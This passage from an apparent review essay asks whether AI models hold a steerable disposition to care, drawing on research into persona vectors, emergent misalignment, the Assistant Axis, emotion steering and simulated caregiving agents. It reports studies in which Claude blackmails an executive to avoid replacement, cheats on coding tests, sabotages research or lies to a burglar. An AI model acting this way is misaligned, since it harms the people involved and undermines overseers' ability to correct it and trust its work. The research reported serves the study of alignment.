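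Researchers also don't know whether the different teams found the same thing. Sun and Zhang, Cadile, and Ha and colleagues each built directions in a version of Qwen 2.5-7B, respectively for altruism, putting people before tasks, and empathic replies. Measuring the angles between these directions at a single layer would be easy. If the directions nearly coincided, that would be the first sign of a structure broader than any one task. If they were close to perpendicular, "care" in this model would probably be several separate things. Steering with each direction on the other teams' tasks would show whether the overlap affects behavior.

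## Can a model's general disposition toward others be located?

A model that splits money evenly with a stranger may still treat people badly in other situations. A general disposition toward others would also affect how the model gives advice, warns of danger and handles secrets. Researchers looking for something this broad have studied models' characters as a whole, and so far they have learned more about malice than about care.

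One of their main tools is the persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers need only a written description of the trait to build one. As Sun and Zhang did for altruism, they take the difference between the model's mean activations for answers given under opposite instructions.

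Researchers can then monitor the trait as well as steer it. Suppose a model's answers average 2 along the malice vector before fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and 7 afterward. The rise would be a warning even if nobody had seen the model misbehave. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, credit Chen and colleagues with showing that persona vectors can detect such shifts and proposing to prevent them by steering the model during training. Steering against a trait after training can also suppress it, though very strong steering makes the model's writing worse overall.

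Like the altruism vector, a persona vector may capture an instruction about how to behave instead of a lasting trait. The method also produces a direction for any trait someone describes, even if that trait isn't a single thing inside the model. It would be more revealing if training that had nothing to do with how to treat people broadly changed how a model treated them.

### Hostility from a narrow task

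In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on one set of answers, they tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it was malicious toward people or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

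Training on each set of wrong answers produced a misaligned model, while training on the correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also occurs in smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

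The OpenAI team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that this kind of hostility is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The written reasoning of some misaligned models included mentions of taking on a "bad boy persona".

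Training on ordinary human mistakes seems less dangerous. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on flawed code and wrong math solutions written by people showed less than 1% misalignment unless they also became incoherent.

### The toxic persona feature

To find the internal cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active on the test prompts and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

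The most powerful of these features responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that assign the model a new persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. Among the models the researchers examined, an increase in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

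The feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when as few as 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad. The test prompts revealed misalignment only when the share reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a similar cause without an SAE. As Wang and colleagues describe the experiment, Soligo's team computed a misaligned model's average activations for misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations for aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. The direction was therefore not specific to one round of fine-tuning.

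These results are good evidence of sufficiency and fair evidence of necessity, but they concern malice. Removing malice need not produce care, just as silencing the attack neurons of virgin male mice did not make them parental. A model steered away from the toxic persona might stop recommending bank robbery without becoming better at noticing that a user is in danger. The misalignment score counts harmful answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model does more good.

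### Ill will or a villain's part?

The toxic persona feature might represent ill will toward people, or it might help determine which character the model plays, with ill will as just one trait of a villainous character. If the feature represents ill will itself, the various ways of mistreating people should become more common together, and the feature should have little to do with style.

Several of the ten features Wang and colleagues found respond to sarcasm, satire, fan fiction or scathing reviews, and the features cause different kinds of misbehavior. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature makes it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire does cause factual errors. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, in addition to the general one.

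Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many characters during its original training on human text. Fine-tuning then strengthens whichever characters make the new examples more likely. Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to a careful assistant, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 1% to a villain, who writes it 50% of the time. If we treat one insecure example as evidence about who is writing, the villain's share becomes

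(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

A second example raises it to about 0.96. The villain's other behaviors, such as recommending bank robbery, also become more likely. Fine-tuning changes a network gradually and does not literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how narrow evidence could select a whole character.

This explanation also fits how easily the researchers reversed the misalignment. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, although the original flaw had nothing to do with health.

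*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found much of the same in four other models, all open-weight. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

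A direction found in a misaligned model might only reflect changes made by fine-tuning. To rule this out, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compared them with matched random directions. Its results support the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already represents.

The view that harmful fine-tuning just moves the assistant toward a villain may still be too simple. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies from question to question, and that activations recorded before fine-tuning partly predict how well aligned the answers will be afterward. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct.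 It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to preserve how its other characters answer questionnaires. If the assistant still became hostile, the loss of distinct characters could not be the whole explanation.

### The assistant as a character

If hostility comes from playing a villain, ordinary helpfulness may also come from playing a character. Anthropic takes roughly this view in its *persona selection model*, which treats human-like behavior in AI assistants as a default rather than something developers have to instill.

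Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant character in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles while answering 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the largest component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as

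v = (average for the default assistant) − (average for the other roles)

Steering toward the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assigned them a persona. The team also steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet been trained as assistants. When asked to complete sentences about themselves, these versions more often wrote as therapists or consultants and described themselves as friendly or kind. The assistant character therefore seems to draw on helpful people in the original training text.

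But the axis does not measure goodwill. A model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, yet the model gives more harmful answers as the demon. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

Qwen has another component that looks more like care. The caregiver, counselor, empath and healer roles are at one end, and the hacker, spy and saboteur are at the other. The default assistant falls in between, which suggests that being the assistant and being caring are largely separate in Qwen. The corresponding component in Llama partly resembles Qwen's, with altruists and idealists at one end, but Gemma's is nearly unrelated. Lu and colleagues interpreted these components by looking at the roles at each end and did not steer along them. Nobody yet knows whether moving Qwen toward the caregiver end would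 change how it treats people.

The assistant character was also less stable than a disposition should be. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the tested models close to the assistant character, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position.

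In one therapy-like conversation, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever, and it missed a possible allusion to suicide. Its words had grown more affectionate as its help got worse. To prevent this kind of drift, the researchers set a minimum score τ along the axis and corrected any activation that fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is scaled to length 1. If v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 2 and h = (1, 0.5), the score h · v is 1. This is 1 below τ, so the formula adds v once and gives (1.6, 1.3), which scores 2. Activations that already score 2 or more stay the same.

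This technique, called activation capping, reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of math, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The team used these same tests to choose the settings, so capping could lower performance more on other tasks. In a rerun of the conversation with the isolated user, the capped model still offered emotional support but also encouraged contact with other people.

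### Loving, calm and desperate

A character's momentary state can matter as much as its general disposition. Sofroniew and colleagues used their directions for emotion words to change such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. The researchers tested an early version of the model because the finished one recognized such tests so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. They steered it with emotion vectors 5% as large as its typical activations.

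| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Desperation also led to misbehavior that was not aimed at anyone. The team gave Claude coding tasks with tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered toward it. In one example, the steered model cheated with no visible emotion in its writing.

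A single variable for good or ill will would not explain these results. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate anger increased it, but extreme anger led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. The executive was safest when Claude was calm, but being calm does not necessarily mean caring about him.

The "loving" direction comes closer to care. In eight test conversations, its activation rose just before Claude's reply, whether the user was nervous about AI, annoyed with Claude or bored with work. This suggests Claude prepares a warm response whatever the user's mood. But steering toward "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users when it should not have.

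One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained why this was unlikely, suggested a way to test it, and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. With strong steering toward "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift". When steered away from "loving", it gave a correct answer that was blunter than the original. The direction evidently controls how warmly Claude expresses itself, and more warmth was not good for this user.

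Another experiment comes closer to testing whether Claude represents need. A user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The larger, dangerous dose increased the activation of "terrified" in the model's later layers. The activation therefore reflected a danger the user had not expressed, but the researchers did not remove it to see whether Claude's warning depended on it.

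Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of emotion directions in Claude for whoever is speaking and another for the other participant. Both sets stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generic people, so these directions are not specific to Claude's assistant character. The researchers could not rule out additional representations that are specific to it.

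They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues, including some where characters hid their feelings. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. This supports the earlier caution against searching for a constant "caring" signal.

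Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the emotion directions might represent kinds of situation rather than emotions. Steering toward "desperate" would then make Claude treat its situation as more hopeless, which could lead to blackmail without anything that works like an emotion. Peiris points out that Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did not report emotion directions and SAE features together for the most important episodes of misbehavior. Having both would help distinguish the two explanations.

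### How far does training in good values carry?

If a model had one variable for goodwill, training it to behave well in one kind of situation should improve its behavior in very different ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether training carries over in this way. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

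Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this material reduced it to about 1%.

A different dataset did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the improvement carried over from advising people to acting alone. The model trained on this dataset also did better than the others on a broader automated test of misbehavior. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

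Training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that values can spread beyond the situations used to teach them, but they do not show whether the training changed the model's general disposition or only a role it plays. A disposition of the whole model should not depend on a name, yet in the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model partly stops playing the character it learned in safety training and falls back on what an AI would do in a dramatic story.

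Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios resembling the test carried over poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The team's successes come from controlled experiments on a few scenarios and fairly old models. Lindsey's assessment is a general judgment, but it reflects later experience with more capable models.

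Training's dependence on carefully written examples is evidence against a single, easily adjusted variable for goodwill. A few thousand examples of insecure code made GPT-4o hostile in general, while thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation barely improved Claude. The comparison is imperfect because Claude already behaved well most of the time, so it had less room to improve.

Kutasov and colleagues measured behavior and did not examine activations. Comparing their models' activations before and after the advice training would show whether the training moved the models along the Assistant Axis, weakened something like the toxic persona feature, or changed something else. They found one sign that the model and its character remain partly separate. Even after learning the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves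 believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

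## Could a drive to care be grown or built into an artificial agent?

Language models learned their representations of care from human text and from later training to be helpful. Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to go further. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He thought developers should therefore stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts", a drive to protect people. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his reason, which is that the only case we know of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

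Hinton also expected most such AI mothers to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want us to die. This is plausible for an agent that already cares. A mother would have a strong reason to refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, since she could foresee the neglect. But this doesn't explain how to create the instinct, and wanting to keep it wouldn't protect it from changes the agent neither chooses nor notices. In October 2026, Hinton questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

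In November 2025, Hinton was asked whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun. He answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes this reply and tries to begin that work. Hinton was still dissatisfied with existing systems in September 2026, when he said in an interview that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

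Which instinct developers copy also matters. A mouse mother keeps her helpless pups warm, fed and in the nest, but human adults would not want an AI to treat them that way. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) instead draws on Alison Gopnik's work to describe a good caregiver as one who supports the other person's growing ability to run their own life.

### Does care need a body?

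The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology of care. The TechCentral.ie article *Geoffrey Hinton* reports Thagard's view that human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms.

The mouse experiments support Thagard's description of care in animals. Hormones prepare a mother's brain and body together, so that she is ready to retrieve her pups at about the time she can feed them. But the experiments don't show that only chemistry can produce care. Hormones work partly by changing galanin neurons' activity and connections, which a programmer could imitate in a simulated network. His objection is stronger if care requires a feeling that depends on a living body. Even then, an AI might protect people reliably without feeling anything for them, which would achieve most of what Hinton wants.

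*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) accepts that bodies matter but argues that engineers could build the missing conditions into artificial agents. An agent that could suffer irreversible damage and that depended on its surroundings to keep going would have reason to care about the other agents there. The paper says that giving machines an interest in their own survival is risky, but that powerful agents with no stake in the world are more dangerous.

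Self-preservation seems a weak basis for maternal care. An agent that looks after others because its survival depends on them has no reason to continue once it can survive alone. Self-preservation is also one of the two subgoals that worry Hinton, who wants AI to care about us more than about itself.

### Why a brain might need a compact hub

A two-week-old mouse can start caring for pups without earlier social experience, so its genes must specify much of the drive. Specifying it is difficult because genes cannot refer to anything the animal will learn later. A human mother's cortex, for example, may learn to represent "my baby is about to fall", but the neurons that represent it differ from person to person.

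Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory of how brains get around this. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge, and a much smaller steering subsystem, which is mostly innate and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem has its own crude detectors for things like a cry or a smell, and it sends rewards and other teaching signals to the rest of the brain. The learning subsystem gradually learns to predict those signals. A parent who has often heard a baby cry after a fall can then feel alarm just from thinking about a fall.

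On this theory, we would expect to find something like the MPOA, a hub for care in the hypothalamus. But Byrnes's division is a simplification. Pregnancy and experience also change the parental circuit, so "innate" can only mean that genes provide a working starting point.

The genome's size gives another reason to expect compact innate structures. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of four possible kinds, so it can hold at most

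3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with perhaps 1,000 connections each. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of the connections would need

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore rely on general rules, such as "cells of this type send their axons to that region". Such rules produce groups of similar cells with similar connections, and the separate pools of galanin neurons look like an example.

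Hormones reach the whole body, so they can act selectively on one type of cell only if its receptors distinguish it from others. Neuroscientists can also identify such a cell type, because they can use genes like those for the receptors as markers.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training artificial networks, has neither problem. It adjusts each weight w according to how the network's error L changes with that particular weight:

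w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If η = 0.1 and the slope is 0.3 for one weight and −0.1 for another, the first weight falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.01. Training corrects every weight individually, so it can spread a tendency to help across the whole network as easily as it can concentrate that tendency in one place.

A language model doesn't need an innate drive to start learning, because the error or reward comes from outside the network. In Byrnes's terms, much of its steering subsystem is the training process, which developers stop before people use the model. So a search inside the finished network might find learned habits of helping but nothing that corresponds to the MPOA.

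Some artificial agents contain a steering system. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes agents with two modules, one for reinforcement and one for action. Evolution sets the weights of the reinforcement module, which stay fixed throughout the agent's life. This module generates the signals that train the action module, and what the action module learns is lost when the agent dies. To get something closer to an animal's caring drive, a researcher could start with this design and let evolution select signals that reward helping the young.

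### Could training produce a module anyway?

Networks can become modular under some selection pressures. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved small networks for a visual task. The networks became very modular when selection penalized each connection as well as rewarding performance, but not when it rewarded performance alone. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon had found that modules also evolved when the task kept changing but its parts stayed the same. Each module could handle one part, and evolution only had to recombine them when the task changed.

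Ordinary training includes pressures that resemble these. Developers often penalize large weights, which discourages unnecessary connections, though much less directly than in the experiment by Clune and colleagues. Language models are also trained on many situations that share a subproblem, and "work out what this person needs" could be one. Reusing one solution would take less of the network's capacity than learning separate ones for nurses, teachers and lifeguards. The directions that control character in language models, including the one behind emergent misalignment, show that a broad tendency can be compact enough to steer.

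A module in a model can be a direction in activation space rather than a cluster of cells. Such a direction can involve every neuron in a layer and still be removed with one subtraction. The absence of a small group of "caring neurons" would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks a compact mechanism for caring.

It is harder to predict whether a model would develop a mechanism used only for care. A mouse must not confuse pups with food or rivals, so natural selection should favor keeping some of the circuits for parenting, feeding and aggression separate. Training usually rewards a language model for care, politeness and obedience all at once, which gives it little pressure to separate them. Developers who wanted a separate mechanism for care could train the model on cases where the three conflict, such as a polite user whose instructions would hurt someone else.

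### Growing a drive in order to dissect it

Another approach is to grow the drive in simulated agents and then study the mechanism behind it. An agent would first learn to survive by itself. Researchers would then add a weaker "baby" agent and make the first agent's reward depend entirely on how long the baby lived. If the agent began to protect the baby in inventive ways, they would test whether it still did so in very different surroundings. They would then use interpretability tools to find the parts responsible, disable them one at a time, and try to redirect them toward a different recipient. Finally, they would rebuild the mechanism from scratch, without whatever else had evolved alongside it, and direct it toward people.

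Infant care may be too simple to be worth so much effort. Perhaps parents merely dislike the sound of crying and enjoy seeing a baby smile, and learn nearly everything else from their culture. That would explain why societies raise children so differently. A few likes and dislikes would be a poor guide for a system far more capable than its makers. Concern for a good friend might be a better model. Byrnes's theory makes this objection more credible, because a steering subsystem can use only fairly simple cues.

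Timing could also be a problem. The most interesting kind of care involves working out what someone will need years from now, and sometimes making them unhappy today to meet that need. If only an agent with nearly human abilities can do this, researchers couldn't study it until dangerous systems were almost here.

Even basic parenting is more complicated than eating when hungry. The parent has to recognize its young, keep track of them, protect them from predators and from their own mistakes, and guess what they need. Genes could not specify a response to every situation, so evolution may have produced something more general. Stray cats, for example, raise kittens in cities quite unlike the places where their ancestors evolved. An artificial agent with roughly a cat's abilities might be enough for studying care, and researchers could copy it, rewind it and test it thousands of times.

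The evidence from mice supports parts of both positions. Mice are far less capable than people, yet they have a caring circuit that neuroscientists can find and manipulate. But neuroscientists have mostly measured simple actions, such as grooming and retrieving pups, and the cues that trigger them can be crude, as the retrieval of rubber pups showed. People also give pets parental attention. An agent with a copied drive might settle on whatever produced the right cues with the least effort, and one rewarded for every moment its baby survived might lock the baby in a safe room.

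### Agents that feed their young

Simulated agents can evolve to look after their offspring without any reward for it. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) placed 2,000 agents with random neural networks in a grid of 10,000 squares. The agents burned energy, regained some by eating plants, and died if they ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce an offspring that inherited a slightly altered copy of its network. It could also feed a neighbor, which used up a plant's worth of its own energy.

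Biologists would expect feeding to spread under a condition known as Hamilton's rule:

r · b > c

Here c is how much the helper loses, b is how much the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. A mouse shares half its genes with a pup, so b has to be more than twice c. These agents' offspring were near copies of their parents, so r was almost 1 and b only had to exceed c.

The researchers raised the benefit of being fed (b) by making infants worse at moving, eating or getting energy from food. Agents then fed one another more and directed a larger share of that feeding to their own offspring. b explained about a quarter of the variation in feeding between runs.

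Each agent could see which of its neighbors were infants and which were its own young. When Taylor-Davies and colleagues removed the signal that marked an agent's own young, the relationship between benefit and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when they placed offspring at random in the grid instead of next to their parents. Much of the parents' apparent care for their own young therefore depended on the young being nearby, where an agent that fed any neighbor would often feed its own child. A drive that depends on this proximity could fail if the surroundings changed.

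*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents rewarded for the survival of their genes, even after their own deaths. At first the agents attacked everyone they met. Later they began to recognize their relatives and attacked them less, and eventually old, infertile agents sacrificed their lives for their families. The reward had made the family's future the agent's own goal, so the sacrifice alone, though it looks like devotion, cannot show whether the network also represented what its relatives needed.

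Finding out would require examining the agents' networks, which Taylor-Davies and colleagues did not do, though they altered what the agents could see and where they were born. There appears to be no published study in which researchers trained or evolved an agent to look after another and then examined its network to find what produced the care. The experiment would not be especially difficult, because the Taylor-Davies networks have only three layers and no memory. A researcher could find the units that respond to infants, ablate them, and check whether the agent stopped feeding its young but still ate and reproduced normally.

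### Shared activity in mice and in agents

Researchers have examined the inner workings of agents with other social goals. Hong's laboratory, which also found MPOA cells that mice use for both parenting and comforting, compared interacting mice with interacting agents in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025). The team recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two mice at once. They then searched for two weighted combinations of neurons, one in each brain, whose activity rose and fell together as much as possible, and called these combinations shared dimensions.

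The shared dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variation in inhibitory neurons' activity, but only about 5% in excitatory neurons. They vanished when a divider separated the mice. Part of the shared activity reflected what the other mouse was doing independently, so the dimensions did not arise just because the animals moved in step.

The team then trained pairs of agents in a simple game. An "explorer" earned rewards for visiting new squares, and a "chaser" earned rewards for running into the explorer. Each agent had its own network of 256 recurrent units. As they learned to play, the two networks developed shared dimensions too. Agents rewarded only for exploring had almost none, even when they had the same view of their partner.

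In the most informative experiment, the researchers removed the chaser's ten strongest shared dimensions just before it chose each action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the chaser relied on these dimensions to interact with its partner. No one can yet do the same experiment in a living brain.

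Shared dimensions seem to reflect how closely two individuals are attending to each other, so a bully would probably have them as well as an attentive parent. That means they aren't evidence about care. The chaser's aim was to get in the explorer's way, and among the mice, pairs that fought more had more shared activity in their inhibitory neurons.

A follow-up study, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, examined behavior somewhat closer to helping by training mice and AI agents to coordinate their actions for shared rewards. Cooperation in mice depended partly on the anterior cingulate cortex, and the agents developed similar strategies and representations. In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, Hong takes the similarity as a sign that both kinds of system share computational principles. But each partner gained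 from cooperating, so neither needed to care about the other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, have extended the search for shared activity to language models, where attention and care will be just as hard to separate.

### Making "self" and "other" overlap

Some neuroscientists link empathy to an overlap between how the brain represents oneself and how it represents others. In a 2024 paper, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to directly increase a similar overlap in the models' representations. They used pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they concerned the model or someone else, and penalized the average squared difference between the two sets of activations. If a layer's activations were (2, 1) for the first prompt and (0, 1) for the second, the penalty would be (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, and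 it would fall to zero once the activations matched.

In the main test, a would-be burglar asked the model which room to go to, and the model could lie to protect the more valuable of two objects.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The method changed the models' behavior a good deal and left their performance on general tasks about the same, but the change probably had little to do with care. A caring agent might well lie to a burglar for the owner's sake. The models may also have confused the two perspectives and named the room they would have chosen themselves, which would look like honesty in this test.

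Too much overlap could make care worse. A mother has to know that her baby is hungry when she is not, and an AI that did not distinguish a user's needs from its own would often get the user's needs wrong. A better test of overlap training would give the model and a user different needs and check whose needs the model tried to meet.

### A gate for care

Balogh built a separate component for care instead of waiting for care to emerge. In his simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, and an agent has two steps to bring it. The agent can earn more by working on a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the agent has to replace it before serving anyone. A fixed scale grades the effect on the person: 1 for no harm, 0.2 for an unmet request and 0 for poisoning.

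During training, a "mother" network judges the agent's proposed actions and blocks harmful ones. Part of the agent, the care measure, learns to reproduce these judgments, and the agent's own rewards never affect it. The measure also accounts for what will still be possible later. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps remain, spending one on the agent's own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it. The measure therefore scores that choice only 0.2.

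If any actions score at least 0.5, a veto then limits the agent to those, and it picks the one it values most. Multiplying the agent's own values by the care scores would be less safe. Suppose serving water is worth 3 to the agent and scores 1, while ignoring the request is worth R and scores 0.2. The products are 3 and 0.2R, so the agent would ignore the request once R exceeds 15. The veto prevents this however large R is, because 0.2 is below the threshold.

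The protection held up well after Balogh removed the mother network. He added two more people and a new way of asking for water, and raised the reward for the agent's own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum. He also tested what would happen if a misleading source, which rated everything as harmless, supplied a fraction f of the measure's later training. The score for an unmet request then drifts toward

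0.2 × (1 − f) + 1 × f = 0.2 + 0.8f

This reaches 0.5 when f = 3/8. At f = 0.35, the veto worked for all 1,500 steps, but at f = 0.40 it began to permit harmful choices after 27 steps. The agent did not make harmful choices at a noticeable rate until at least 129 steps after the veto had failed, so monitoring the care measure would have given an earlier warning than watching the agent's behavior.

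Further learning can also damage care by changing the representations it depends on. In another experiment, Balogh trained networks to represent harmless and harmful speech more alike. Without protection, they began to misjudge as many as 18 kinds of action. He prevented this by shortening or rejecting any training step that would leave the network unable to make every required judgment by a fixed margin. The protected networks learned a second task as well and made no such errors. This is one answer to Hinton's worry about whether care can last, but it works only in a world small enough for someone to list every required judgment in advance.

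Balogh's gate has the properties of a dedicated circuit. An agent with the gate caused no avoidable harm from any of 162 starting situations, while an agent with the same rewards but no gate caused avoidable harm in 144 of them and earned about three times as much for itself. The gate is easy to find because Balogh built it in. He also defined harm and reduced every situation to one of a few dozen roles, so the agent never had to work out from someone's words that they needed help. A language model would have to do that before a gate like this could protect anyone.

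The rest of the agent remains indifferent to the people it serves and would benefit if the gate were removed, whereas the mother in Hinton's analogy would keep her instinct because she cares about the child. Balogh's agent is never given the choice to keep or remove its gate, and he has no general result on which it would choose. In a related analysis, he let a learning agent switch off the mother network and calculated how small its reward for care had to be, relative to its other rewards, before it would do so.

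## Would strengthening such a structure make a model safer?

If researchers found a direction for care in a language model, they could try strengthening it. Nobody appears to have done this with a direction that passes all six tests described earlier. The closest experiments strengthened traits that people easily mistake for care, such as a warm tone or an apparent wish for friendship.

### Training models to be warm

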